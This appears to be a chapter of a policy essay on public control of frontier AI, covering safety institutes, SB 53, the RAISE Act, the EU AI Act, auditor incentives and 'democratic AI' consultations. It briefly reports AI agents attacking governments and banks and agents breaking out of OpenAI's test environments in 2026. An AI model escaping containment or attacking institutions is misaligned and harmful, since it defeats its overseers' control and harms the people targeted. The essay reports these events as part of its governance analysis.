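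On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI systems that help build their successors. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes its judgment that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Companies that want to reassure customers would be unlikely to choose those words. An institute can also benefit from raising alarm, and the government had promised this one another £120 million in October, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. Even so, the letter is strong evidence against the idea that the institute stopped working on loss of control when it was renamed.

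Taxpayers fund the British AI Safety Institute, but its access to models depends on the voluntary cooperation of AI companies, which the American government can influence. The institute's *Fourth progress report* records that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta agreed to collaborate on evaluations. No law obliges them to continue. In September 2026, according to a Politico report cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

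The institute never had the power to stop models, so there was no such power for anyone to capture. It could still prolong the present system if ministers treat its testing as a substitute for law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, uses testing as a reason to legislate. The MPs praise the institute but list ten gaps in the arrangements around it, starting with undefined risk thresholds and no legal right of access to models. They want a separate regulator that could pause dangerous training, prohibit a release and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the institute would supply the evidence.

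If Parliament passes such a bill, the institute will have done a lot to open the way for supporters of public control. Burnham hadn't gone that far by the start of December. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes him asking companies to be transparent, offering them the institute's help with evaluations, and planning an international agreement for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

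The American mandate changed more. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce based its institute on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The department's June 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* instead makes CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government. CAISI still tests models under voluntary agreements, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It must also guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

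Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Chris MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* includes a description of the change as a "continuation" of the core mission, while Paulo Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis move from safety to secure innovation. Both had a point. The tests survived, and the institute had no more power to block a release in late 2024 than CAISI has now. But a body whose duties include defending companies from foreign regulators has a conflict of interest when it finds a fault that those regulators would want to know about. The term "demonstrable risks", read strictly, also excludes dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, and loss of control was largely undemonstrated in 2025. Although both institutes dropped "safety" from their names, the American one is a better candidate for capture than the British one on their mandates alone.

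### From company policy to law

California's legislature tried to regulate frontier models in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill, Anthropic judged after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

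In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and not punish employees who raise safety concerns. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on dangerous releases, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after its sponsors accepted amendments that brought it close to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

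| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | A share of the training cost | $1 million | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

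Both states kept the requirement to write and publish a framework, which companies were already doing, and left out the ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk, which would have let a court question a company's decision to release a model. This could reflect regulatory capture, or a compromise by legislators who doubted that anyone could yet define an unreasonable risk.

The laws made the voluntary practice binding in one respect, because a company that breaks its own framework now breaks the law. But the company still writes the framework, and California's SB 53 prohibits misleading the public about it without requiring it to be strict. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, SB 53 required it only to publish the new version and explain the change. A fine of $1 million is also small for a company that investors value at more than a trillion dollars.

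The European Union passed a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024 and then had independent experts work out the details in a code of practice. The Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The code was published in July 2025 after several rounds of comment from companies, academics and campaigners. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

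Signatories of the code promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. They define "unacceptable" themselves, much as they do in their own frameworks, but they must justify the definition to a public body that can act on its own view. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Meta rejected the code but is still subject to the AI Act. For someone who wants public control, this measure opens the way more clearly than any other described here, provided that the Commission uses its powers. Until the Commission overrules a company on a release, there is evidence only of what the law permits.

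The measures also differ in who can revoke them. Only the EU's legislators can repeal the AI Act, although they have shown they are willing to postpone parts of it. US state AI laws are less secure, because Congress could override them, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

So far, California hasn't used SB 53 as a reason to refuse stronger rules, though one might expect it to after a capture. On 18 November 2026, Newsom published recommendations from a panel of four experts, including a power like the one he had vetoed. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the panel wants the state to set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies, to require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and to let state officials order an immediate shutdown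 in an emergency. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

SB 53 deserves only part of the credit. Newsom convened the panel after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and companies, and he might have done so without the earlier law. SB 53 gave the panel a reporting system to tighten and a legal definition of catastrophic risk to build on. The law defines that risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. The panel's recommendations are not law, although the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

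### Who chooses the auditor

Under SB 53, companies mostly report on themselves. In 2026 California added two laws to make outside checks more credible, both backed by OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Illinois legislators also considered outside audits in a bill, SB 315.

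Even a competent auditor can depend too much on the company it audits. AI companies currently usually choose their own auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. This pressure need not come from fees, since METR is a nonprofit that relies mainly on donations. Evaluators also depend on companies for access to unreleased models.

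The incentive can be written as an inequality. Let *q* be the chance that a company drops an auditor after a critical report, and *F* the value of the future work the auditor would lose. Let *d* be the chance that somebody later exposes a falsely reassuring report, and *L* what the auditor would lose then. An auditor who cares only about its own interests will report honestly when

*d* × *L* > *q* × *F*.

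Suppose, for illustration, that *F* is $10 million and *q* is 30%, so honesty costs the auditor $3 million on average. If *d* is 10% and exposure would lose the auditor only this client, *L* is also $10 million and a false report costs $1 million on average, which gives the auditor a reason to keep quiet. If the state can revoke the auditor's licence, and the auditor would then lose $50 million of work across all its clients, a false report costs $5 million on average and honesty is cheaper.

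California's panel recommends licensing auditors, which raises *L*. It also asks the state to consider assigning auditors to companies, which would bring *q* close to zero. AI companies would then no longer choose their auditors, but they would still pay them, plus a surcharge on the auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service.

An experiment in India suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat that had to commission pollution audits. Some plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. Others were randomly assigned an auditor who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that a second team might repeat the measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant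 met the legal limit, and their plants then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so random assignment may not explain the whole effect. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the danger of an AI model, so *d* is likely to be higher in Gujarat than in California.

Audits of finished models also miss what happens during training, when several of the incidents of 2026 took place. In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. METR and Redwood Research's pilot review at OpenAI showed that such access can be productive. But a company that volunteers to admit evaluators also decides whom to admit, on what terms and for how long. This may be enough for supporters of company-led AI if the evaluators can publish their findings, but supporters of public control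 need someone outside the company to have the right to send evaluators in.

Australia may supply that right. On 10 November 2026 its government announced mandatory standards for frontier AI companies, to be enforced by a new regulator. A parliamentary committee then proposed how this could work. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee recommends embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" and suggests that companies training abroad could comply through the international network of safety institutes. A country with few frontier developers could then rely on inspections done elsewhere. The committee would also bar regulators from basing penalties on certain information that companies must hand over, which gives up some punishment to encourage candour. Parliament hasn't yet enacted any of this.

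Auditors could become incumbents too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a forecast that the world market for AI assurance, which includes testing and verification, could reach $276 billion by 2030, and they want Britain to win a share. Firms that make their money testing frontier models depend on other companies continuing to build them, so they will have reasons to support more testing but few to support a long pause.

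### Slowing down together

"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, received endorsements from companies that a coordinated slowdown would bind. In September, Amodei adopted the letter's title phrase and proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation among governments. He committed Anthropic only to the first, because one company can't coordinate alone.

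On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It includes nothing comparable to the proposal to coordinate the pace of development, and Trump vowed at the time never to "stifle" AI.

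The accord's adopters kept the elements of the letter and Amodei's essay that let every company continue at full speed, and omitted the slowdown. The companies had asked for more than the president would accept, so the usual suspicion that industry weakens a government's plan doesn't fit. A national government whose policy is to lead in AI is also an incumbent of the present system. The accord may not be a reduced version of the slowdown, however, because Trump had never supported one and the signatories may have wanted quick agreement on audits. Under the accord, companies pay for their own controls, and any of them can withdraw.

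Companies could endorse a slowdown with little risk of having to slow down if they expected the government to refuse. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence that at least some of this support was sincere. A better test would be whether the companies lobby for a law that sets the pace of development and names a body to enforce it.

Congress is unlikely to pass strong AI rules soon. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects the Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so with 250 and 56 seats a united party would still need 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin, who favours strong rules, thinks a bill that could win those votes might have to be too weak to be of much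 use. He is more hopeful about whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and emergency shutdown powers. By his figures, public opinion is not the obstacle, since 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly.

### Does a workable rule need the industry's support?

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine the management of information. Seven each mentioned the industry's social status and its influence on the media. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at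 the expense of others.

The counts show only which channels the experts thought of, so they don't measure how often any channel changed a decision. The seventeen interviews also took place before the laws of 2025 and 2026, so they provide little evidence about those laws. Still, agenda-setting would explain why so many legislators started from the safety framework, a document that companies had already written. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use AI safety itself as a defence against regulatory oversight. Agenda-setting is hard to study because it often leaves no record. Formal comments to regulators are recorded, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how they bring evidence into rulemaking.

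The AI industry also funds opposing sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A law described as having "industry support" may therefore be backed by one company and opposed by its rivals.

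Some people think AI rules can work only with the companies' support, and they have good arguments. Regulators need information that only the companies have. The British institute can't test a model it hasn't received, and the MPs who examined its work noted that most developers of the best models are outside British jurisdiction. Opposition can also defeat a bill, as the fate of SB 1047 suggests. SB 53 became law with Anthropic's endorsement, and California now has a law it can strengthen. A modest law may do more good than a strict bill that a governor vetoes. Some sceptics of regulation add that the danger of capture by technology companies is exaggerated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that these companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies would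 also press a central AI regulator to protect them.

That last argument doesn't answer the worry that Wei and colleagues recorded, because a company that wants weak rules has no need to lobby for a barrier against its competitors. The argument from information is stronger, but it carries a risk. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies for expertise, and those companies have their own interests. Public institutes reduce this dependence by giving governments their own experts, which is one of the best reasons to fund the institutes.

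The argument also confuses a company's cooperation with its approval. American carmakers fought the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, which required cuts of about 90% in the main exhaust pollutants within a few years. They said the deadlines were impossible and won several delays. But most new cars had catalytic converters by 1975, and carmakers largely met the targets for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in the early 1980s. The rule could work without the companies' approval, but it required engineers who could build a cleaner car and a market too large to abandon. California and the European Union may be large enough to regulate AI in the same way, but a smaller country acting alone probably isn't.

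When an AI company supports a rule, legislators learn that the rule is feasible, but they learn less about whether it will change anything. They learn most when a company backs a provision that is likely to block one of its own releases. When California's panel reported, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged to see progress on issues like independent evaluation, which it already practises and had promised to extend. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December and can then propose bills based on the panel's recommendations. If Anthropic or OpenAI supports letting state officials shut down its models, and still does after the details are settled, that will be much better evidence of a rule that changes something than their backing for a register of auditors.

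## Public participation and "democratic AI"

Laws give the public control over AI companies through elected representatives. Since 2023, some companies have also asked members of the public directly how their models should behave, and they often call these projects democratic. Almost nobody objects to the word, so an incumbent can easily adopt it. Whether the public gains any power depends on what the company means by "democratic".

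### Four meanings

"Democratic AI" can mean AI that almost anyone can use, AI whose behaviour the public helps to decide, AI that a public body owns, or AI built in a democratic country. None of these implies the others. For example, a free chatbot may follow rules that one company wrote in private, and a government laboratory may own a model that the public cannot use.

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) divides the democratisation of AI into use, development, profits and governance. Democratising use and development means giving many people access, either to use the finished tool or to help build and modify it. Democratising profits means spreading the money, for example through taxes. Governance concerns who makes decisions, including those about a model's behaviour. The list does not include public ownership or national origin.

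Seger and colleagues argue that governance takes precedence over the other three, because the public may decide that it wants less access. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would benefit much from using an AI drug-discovery tool, and someone could use it to find new poisons. If citizens voted to restrict the tool, a company that released it to everyone would be overruling them, even if it called the release democratic. Seger and colleagues suggest that people who mean only access should say "broad accessibility".

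Many researchers use the word "democratisation" without explaining what they mean by it. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on AI and language technology that use the word. In 59% of them, the researchers did not state what would bring democratisation about, and in 75% they did not state its purpose. Those who gave a purpose mainly wanted more people to be able to use the technology without expertise.

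Wide access to AI does little to bring about binding public control, because the companies still decide what to train and release. It may even prolong the present system, since people who rely on a chatbot every day have a reason to oppose restrictions on the company that runs it.

### How OpenAI's use of the word changed

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI*, published on 25 May 2023, offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in setting rules for AI systems. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate and "ultimately decide on an outcome" by transparent means. The results would not be binding, "at least for now". But OpenAI wrote that no single individual, company "or even country" should dictate such decisions, and it presented the grants as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it.

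OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (16 January 2024) described what ten winning teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, had learned. Many found that public opinion changed often, even from one day to the next. Some noticed that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. One team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, of Republicans and of independents. OpenAI then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models.

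That work fed into the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (12 February 2025) mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people and said the company wanted much broader public input in future.

Three months later, OpenAI (2025) used the word in a second sense. On 7 May, it launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments help with data centres, a customised ChatGPT for their citizens and a joint fund for start-ups. It defined democratic AI as AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles", such as people's freedom to choose how they use AI, limits on governments' use of AI to gather power, and a free market. It also called a close partnership with the US government "the best way to advance democratic AI". In its approach to security for the programme, published the same month, OpenAI aimed for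 a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI". In June, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), addressed to Europe, contrasted this kind of AI with China's "autocratic version".

OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reported that global expansion is one key to making the company's huge investments pay off, and that partner countries also agree to invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Hendrix (2025), in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell “Democratic” AI*, treated "democratic AI" as branding and questioned the company's alliance with Washington at a time when, in his view, American democracy was faltering.

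OpenAI keeps control of the rules in these partnerships. Its *Our approach to localization* allows a national version to differ in language or tone but not to override the binding rules of the Model Spec. This limits what a partner country's voters can decide about the chatbot, but it also protects them from a government that wants the chatbot to repeat its propaganda. OpenAI promises to tell users when the law has forced it to remove something.

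OpenAI continued to seek public input under another name. For its *Collective alignment* (27 August 2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible answers to each prompt and explaining their choice. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and on average people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned the limits of speech, such as political or sexual content. Researchers and an automated system turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI decided which to adopt through an internal review. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

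In 2026 OpenAI used the word "democratic" in several senses. Before a February summit in New Delhi, Sam Altman predicted that India would help define AI's future "in a way only a democracy can" (Open Magazine, *What Is ‘Democratic AI’?*). On 26 April, OpenAI published an update to its principles (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*). The first principle is democratisation, which The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* describes as combining AI access for everyone with decisions made through democratic processes instead of by AI companies alone. The Decoder objects that OpenAI can remain a central provider under this principle while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation.

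This is a clear example of translation. OpenAI kept the word and still consulted people, but its Model Spec study left out the part of its 2023 definition in which the group itself decides. The company dropped the ambition to let the group decide, which the 2026 principles partly restore in words. It would go too far to say that OpenAI captured a working form of public control, because the 2023 experiments had no power over its decisions either.

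### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic went beyond consulting the public and trained a model on what people said. Its method, Constitutional AI, replaces some of the human feedback in training with feedback from an AI model. The AI model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle from a written list, called a constitution. Anthropic's employees wrote the original list. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input to technology, asked the public to write another.

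*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative in age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who weren't already familiar with generative AI, because participants in a pilot without this filter had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers provided 21 examples to start with, and each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

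The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements that it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, leaving 275 statements. One of the rejected statements was that AI should report illegal activity. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* lists many such judgement calls and accepts that reasonable people could disagree with them.

To choose among the 275, the researchers sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, one of 708 people and one of 386. If *p* is the share of the larger group that agrees with a statement and *q* is the share of the smaller group, the statement's score is

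*p* × *q*.

Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to pass, which took more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group agree with a statement. If everyone votes, it has 86.2% support overall, but it scores 0.665 and fails. A statement with 86% and 85% support, respectively, has slightly less support overall, 85.6%, but scores 0.731 and passes.

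This rule protects the smaller group, but it also removes the questions that people most need a fair way to decide. The researchers left out a statement that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because neither had enough agreement across the groups. The principles that passed can still conflict, and the researchers left the model to resolve those conflicts. They set the agreement threshold so that the public list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's constitution.

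About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. To compare their effects, the researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
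| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The ratings work like chess ratings, and a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the difference in harmlessness only just statistically significant. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested, especially disability. It declined to give political opinions more often, but was more likely to answer factual questions that some people dispute. When asked whether the Moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. None of the tests directly measured how faithfully either model followed its constitution.

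Neither test model became a product, but Anthropic used one principle in its commercial models. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the constitution for the March 2024 models added an instruction to be understanding of, and accessible to, people with disabilities. Most of the other principles had not changed since May 2023.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind the values it wants its models to have. It sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of the model, and it plans to consult more experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology. The new document may well produce better models, since a list of separate principles gave them little help when principles conflicted. But Anthropic consulted a narrower group about it than the thousand Americans it consulted in 2023.

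The experiment doesn't meet the definition of capture, because Anthropic never promised to adopt the public constitution. Anthropic took one uncontroversial principle from research it had paid for, and it can remove that principle at any time. The procedure might have given the public real influence if Anthropic had agreed to repeat it and accept the results.

### An assembly in Taiwan

The Collective Intelligence Project also supported "alignment assemblies", which bring ordinary people together to discuss AI. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held one online in March 2024 about fraudulent investment advertisements. People in Taiwan were losing large sums to these advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected about 450 volunteers to resemble the population. The participants deliberated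 by video in groups of about ten.

Audrey Tang, then digital minister, has described strong support for two proposals. Advertisers would have to confirm their identity with a digital signature, and platforms that ran unsigned advertisements would share liability for victims' losses. The ministry had no legal duty to adopt either proposal and could not pass a law by itself. In July 2024, however, the legislature passed an anti-fraud act that requires large platforms to verify advertisers and remove fraudulent advertisements. Platforms that fail to do so share liability in some cases.

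The assembly may have given legislators confidence that the public would support strict rules. It probably doesn't deserve all the credit, since fraud was already a major political issue and Taiwan had tightened its rules on investment advertising in 2023. The ministry also had an easier decision than an AI company would, because the proposals mainly burdened foreign platforms, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI has to accept limits on itself when it consults the public about its own models.

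### Participation after the decision

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which companies use public participation to make their products look legitimate. People already take part in building AI, often without pay or even knowing it, for example when they label images to prove to a website that they are human. Formal consultations tend to be short and on the designers' terms. Sloane and colleagues want designers to treat participation as work, and they want participants to have lasting relationships with designers and a real share of power.

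OpenAI listed participation-washing among the dangers in its call for grant proposals, so it knew of the problem from the start. But it limited the call to questions about model behaviour, such as when a chatbot should give medical advice, because it could change a model's behaviour and compare the results. Participants had no say in whether the company should train a more powerful model or how soon it should release one. In the 2025 study, OpenAI also chose the prompts and generated the answers that people ranked.

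High agreement between the public and a company is weak evidence of the public's influence. Suppose participants and a company judge the same 1,000 cases and agree on 800. The company could have ignored the participants and still agreed with them 80% of the time. If it then adopts their position in 50 of the 200 disagreements, agreement rises to 85%, but the participants have changed the company's position in only a quarter of the cases where they disagreed. OpenAI says it adopted some proposed changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. A count of each kind, weighted by importance, would be better evidence of influence than the rate of agreement.

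Huang and colleagues raised a related worry about their own experiment. They took seriously the risk of claiming democratic legitimacy for a model's principles, and they warned that their work could distract from the need for public input into how AI companies govern themselves. Their concerns support the criticism and show that people who run such exercises can be honest about their limits.

Defenders reply that somebody has to develop the methods before any company or government can rely on them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) treats Anthropic's experiment and Meta's Community Forums, in which members of the public deliberate on questions the company faces, as first steps. It proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels", with milestones that would let outsiders judge how far an organisation has moved towards democratic decisions. Advisory exercises may also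 raise expectations. Two of OpenAI's grant teams found that people who had taken part were more likely to believe that the public could help guide AI. A company may eventually welcome a binding process too. Seger and colleagues point out that it can then hand over decisions that would anger some of its stakeholders whatever it chose.

The reply has the same structure and weakness as the Trojan horse argument. Advisory exercises can lead to binding ones, but at OpenAI and Anthropic they haven't yet. The methods improved between 2023 and 2025, but the public's formal power over decisions did not grow. OpenAI's later study covered more countries and used concrete examples instead of general statements, and OpenAI published the data.

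A company could test the defenders' claim by promising in advance to follow the public's decisions on a few questions. Before consulting anyone, it would publish the questions, the level of support a proposal needs in each group, and a date for putting the result into effect. It could still refuse a proposal on safety grounds if it explained each refusal publicly. The company would keep control of training and release decisions, so the promise would do more for the company-led future than for binding public control. But if companies won't make this promise even for questions about a chatbot's tone, they are unlikely to let the public decide whether to release a model.

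### A model in public hands

A public body can avoid depending on a company's promises by building its own model. Seger and colleagues mention an early attempt, BLOOM, which the French government funded and the company Hugging Face coordinated. More than 1,000 volunteers spent a year on it, and the model worked in 46 languages. The most complete recent example is Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and its training data covered more than 1,000 languages.

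Apertus is controlled very differently from ChatGPT. The developers of Apertus published the weights, the training code and the methods for assembling the data, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model. They excluded from the training data material from websites that had asked AI developers not to collect it. A Swiss hospital could adapt the model and run it on its own computers, and would keep its copy even if the universities stopped working on it. But researchers made most of the decisions, including which principles should guide the model's answers on contested subjects. The Swiss public therefore has little direct say in how its publicly owned model behaves.

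Taxpayers provide most of the money, through the universities and the supercomputing centre. The developers therefore don't have to please investors, although parliament can cut their budget to save money. The sums are tiny by the industry's standards. Scientists also use Alps, the supercomputer that trained Apertus, for weather forecasting and other research. It cost about 100 million Swiss francs, while OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on Stargate.

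Apertus still depends on commercial suppliers. Alps contains more than 10,000 chips from the American company Nvidia. In January 2025 the US government announced a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips Switzerland could import, but dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. Swiss customers can use the model through Swisscom, a majority state-owned telecommunications company, but most people elsewhere download it from Hugging Face or use a commercial cloud service.

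Apertus was already well behind the best commercial systems when it appeared, and it is far less capable than the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environments in 2026. It doesn't put pressure on the companies at the frontier, but it is useful as a base for research and for public services that need a modest model they can inspect.

Apertus is a plausible transformative innovation (H2+) on a small scale. Like the public testing institutes, it gives governments their own experts, in this case engineers who have trained a large model. It also gives governments a fallback if a company threatens to withdraw its service. For a supporter of binding public control, these benefits help somewhat to open the way to it, but Apertus gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous system elsewhere. The benefits would help less if politicians cited Apertus as proof of national independence while their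 ministries bought most of their AI from American companies.

A much more capable public model would raise a harder problem, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. In 2023 Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked within about a week. Publishing the weights of Apertus carries little risk because its capabilities are modest. If a public laboratory ever built a frontier model, it would have to choose between the openness that protects Apertus from capture and the power to withdraw a dangerous model, which binding public control requires.

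## Whether the two kinds can be told apart early

Apertus could help Swiss officials learn how to govern AI, or it could become an excuse for ministries that buy nearly everything from American companies. The outcome depends on decisions politicians haven't made yet. Many innovations are in this position when they are new, so a sceptic has good reason to doubt that anyone can tell H2+ from H2− in time to act.

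### The sceptical argument

The sceptic's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an innovation is transformative or sustaining depends on its later effects on the first and third horizons.
2. Those effects depend on what other people do with the innovation after they adopt it.
3. While the innovation is new, what they will do is unsettled.
4. Therefore nobody can read the label off the innovation while it is new.

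Sharpe and colleagues accept much of this. They write that incremental and transformative change are hard to tell apart because transformation is "often apparent only after it has occurred".

Intentions are a poor guide to results, which is a reason to keep the first premise rather than classify innovations by what their makers intend. The second premise holds for most innovations, but more strongly for some than for others. An app that coordinates buses and trains depends heavily on the city that adopts it, while a seat belt does the same job in any car.

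The argument depends on what "unsettled" means in the third premise. If it means only that people could still act in more than one way, the premise is nearly always true, but it shows only that nobody can be certain of the label. If it means that nobody has any evidence about how people will act, every early label would be a guess, but the premise is often false. For example, someone who knew in 1990 that supermarkets need uniform vegetables all year round had good evidence about which parts of organic farming supermarkets would keep.

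Time also settles the label less than the sceptic assumes, because the opening effect is a change in the chance of H3. An innovation may have made H3 more likely even if H3 never came, or may have contributed nothing to an H3 that did come. A good lock likewise lowers the chance of a burglary even in a house that burglars later enter. Even in hindsight, we can't observe what would have happened without the innovation, so few innovations could be labelled if a label required certainty.

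### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the central passage. Early in a technology's life people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

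Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates this as a formal dilemma. People can either try to control a technology by predicting its consequences or react to them as they unfold. Both approaches fail, because predictions are unreliable and the technology has become rigid by the time people react. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the harm, but change is difficult because so many other technologies have grown up around the car.

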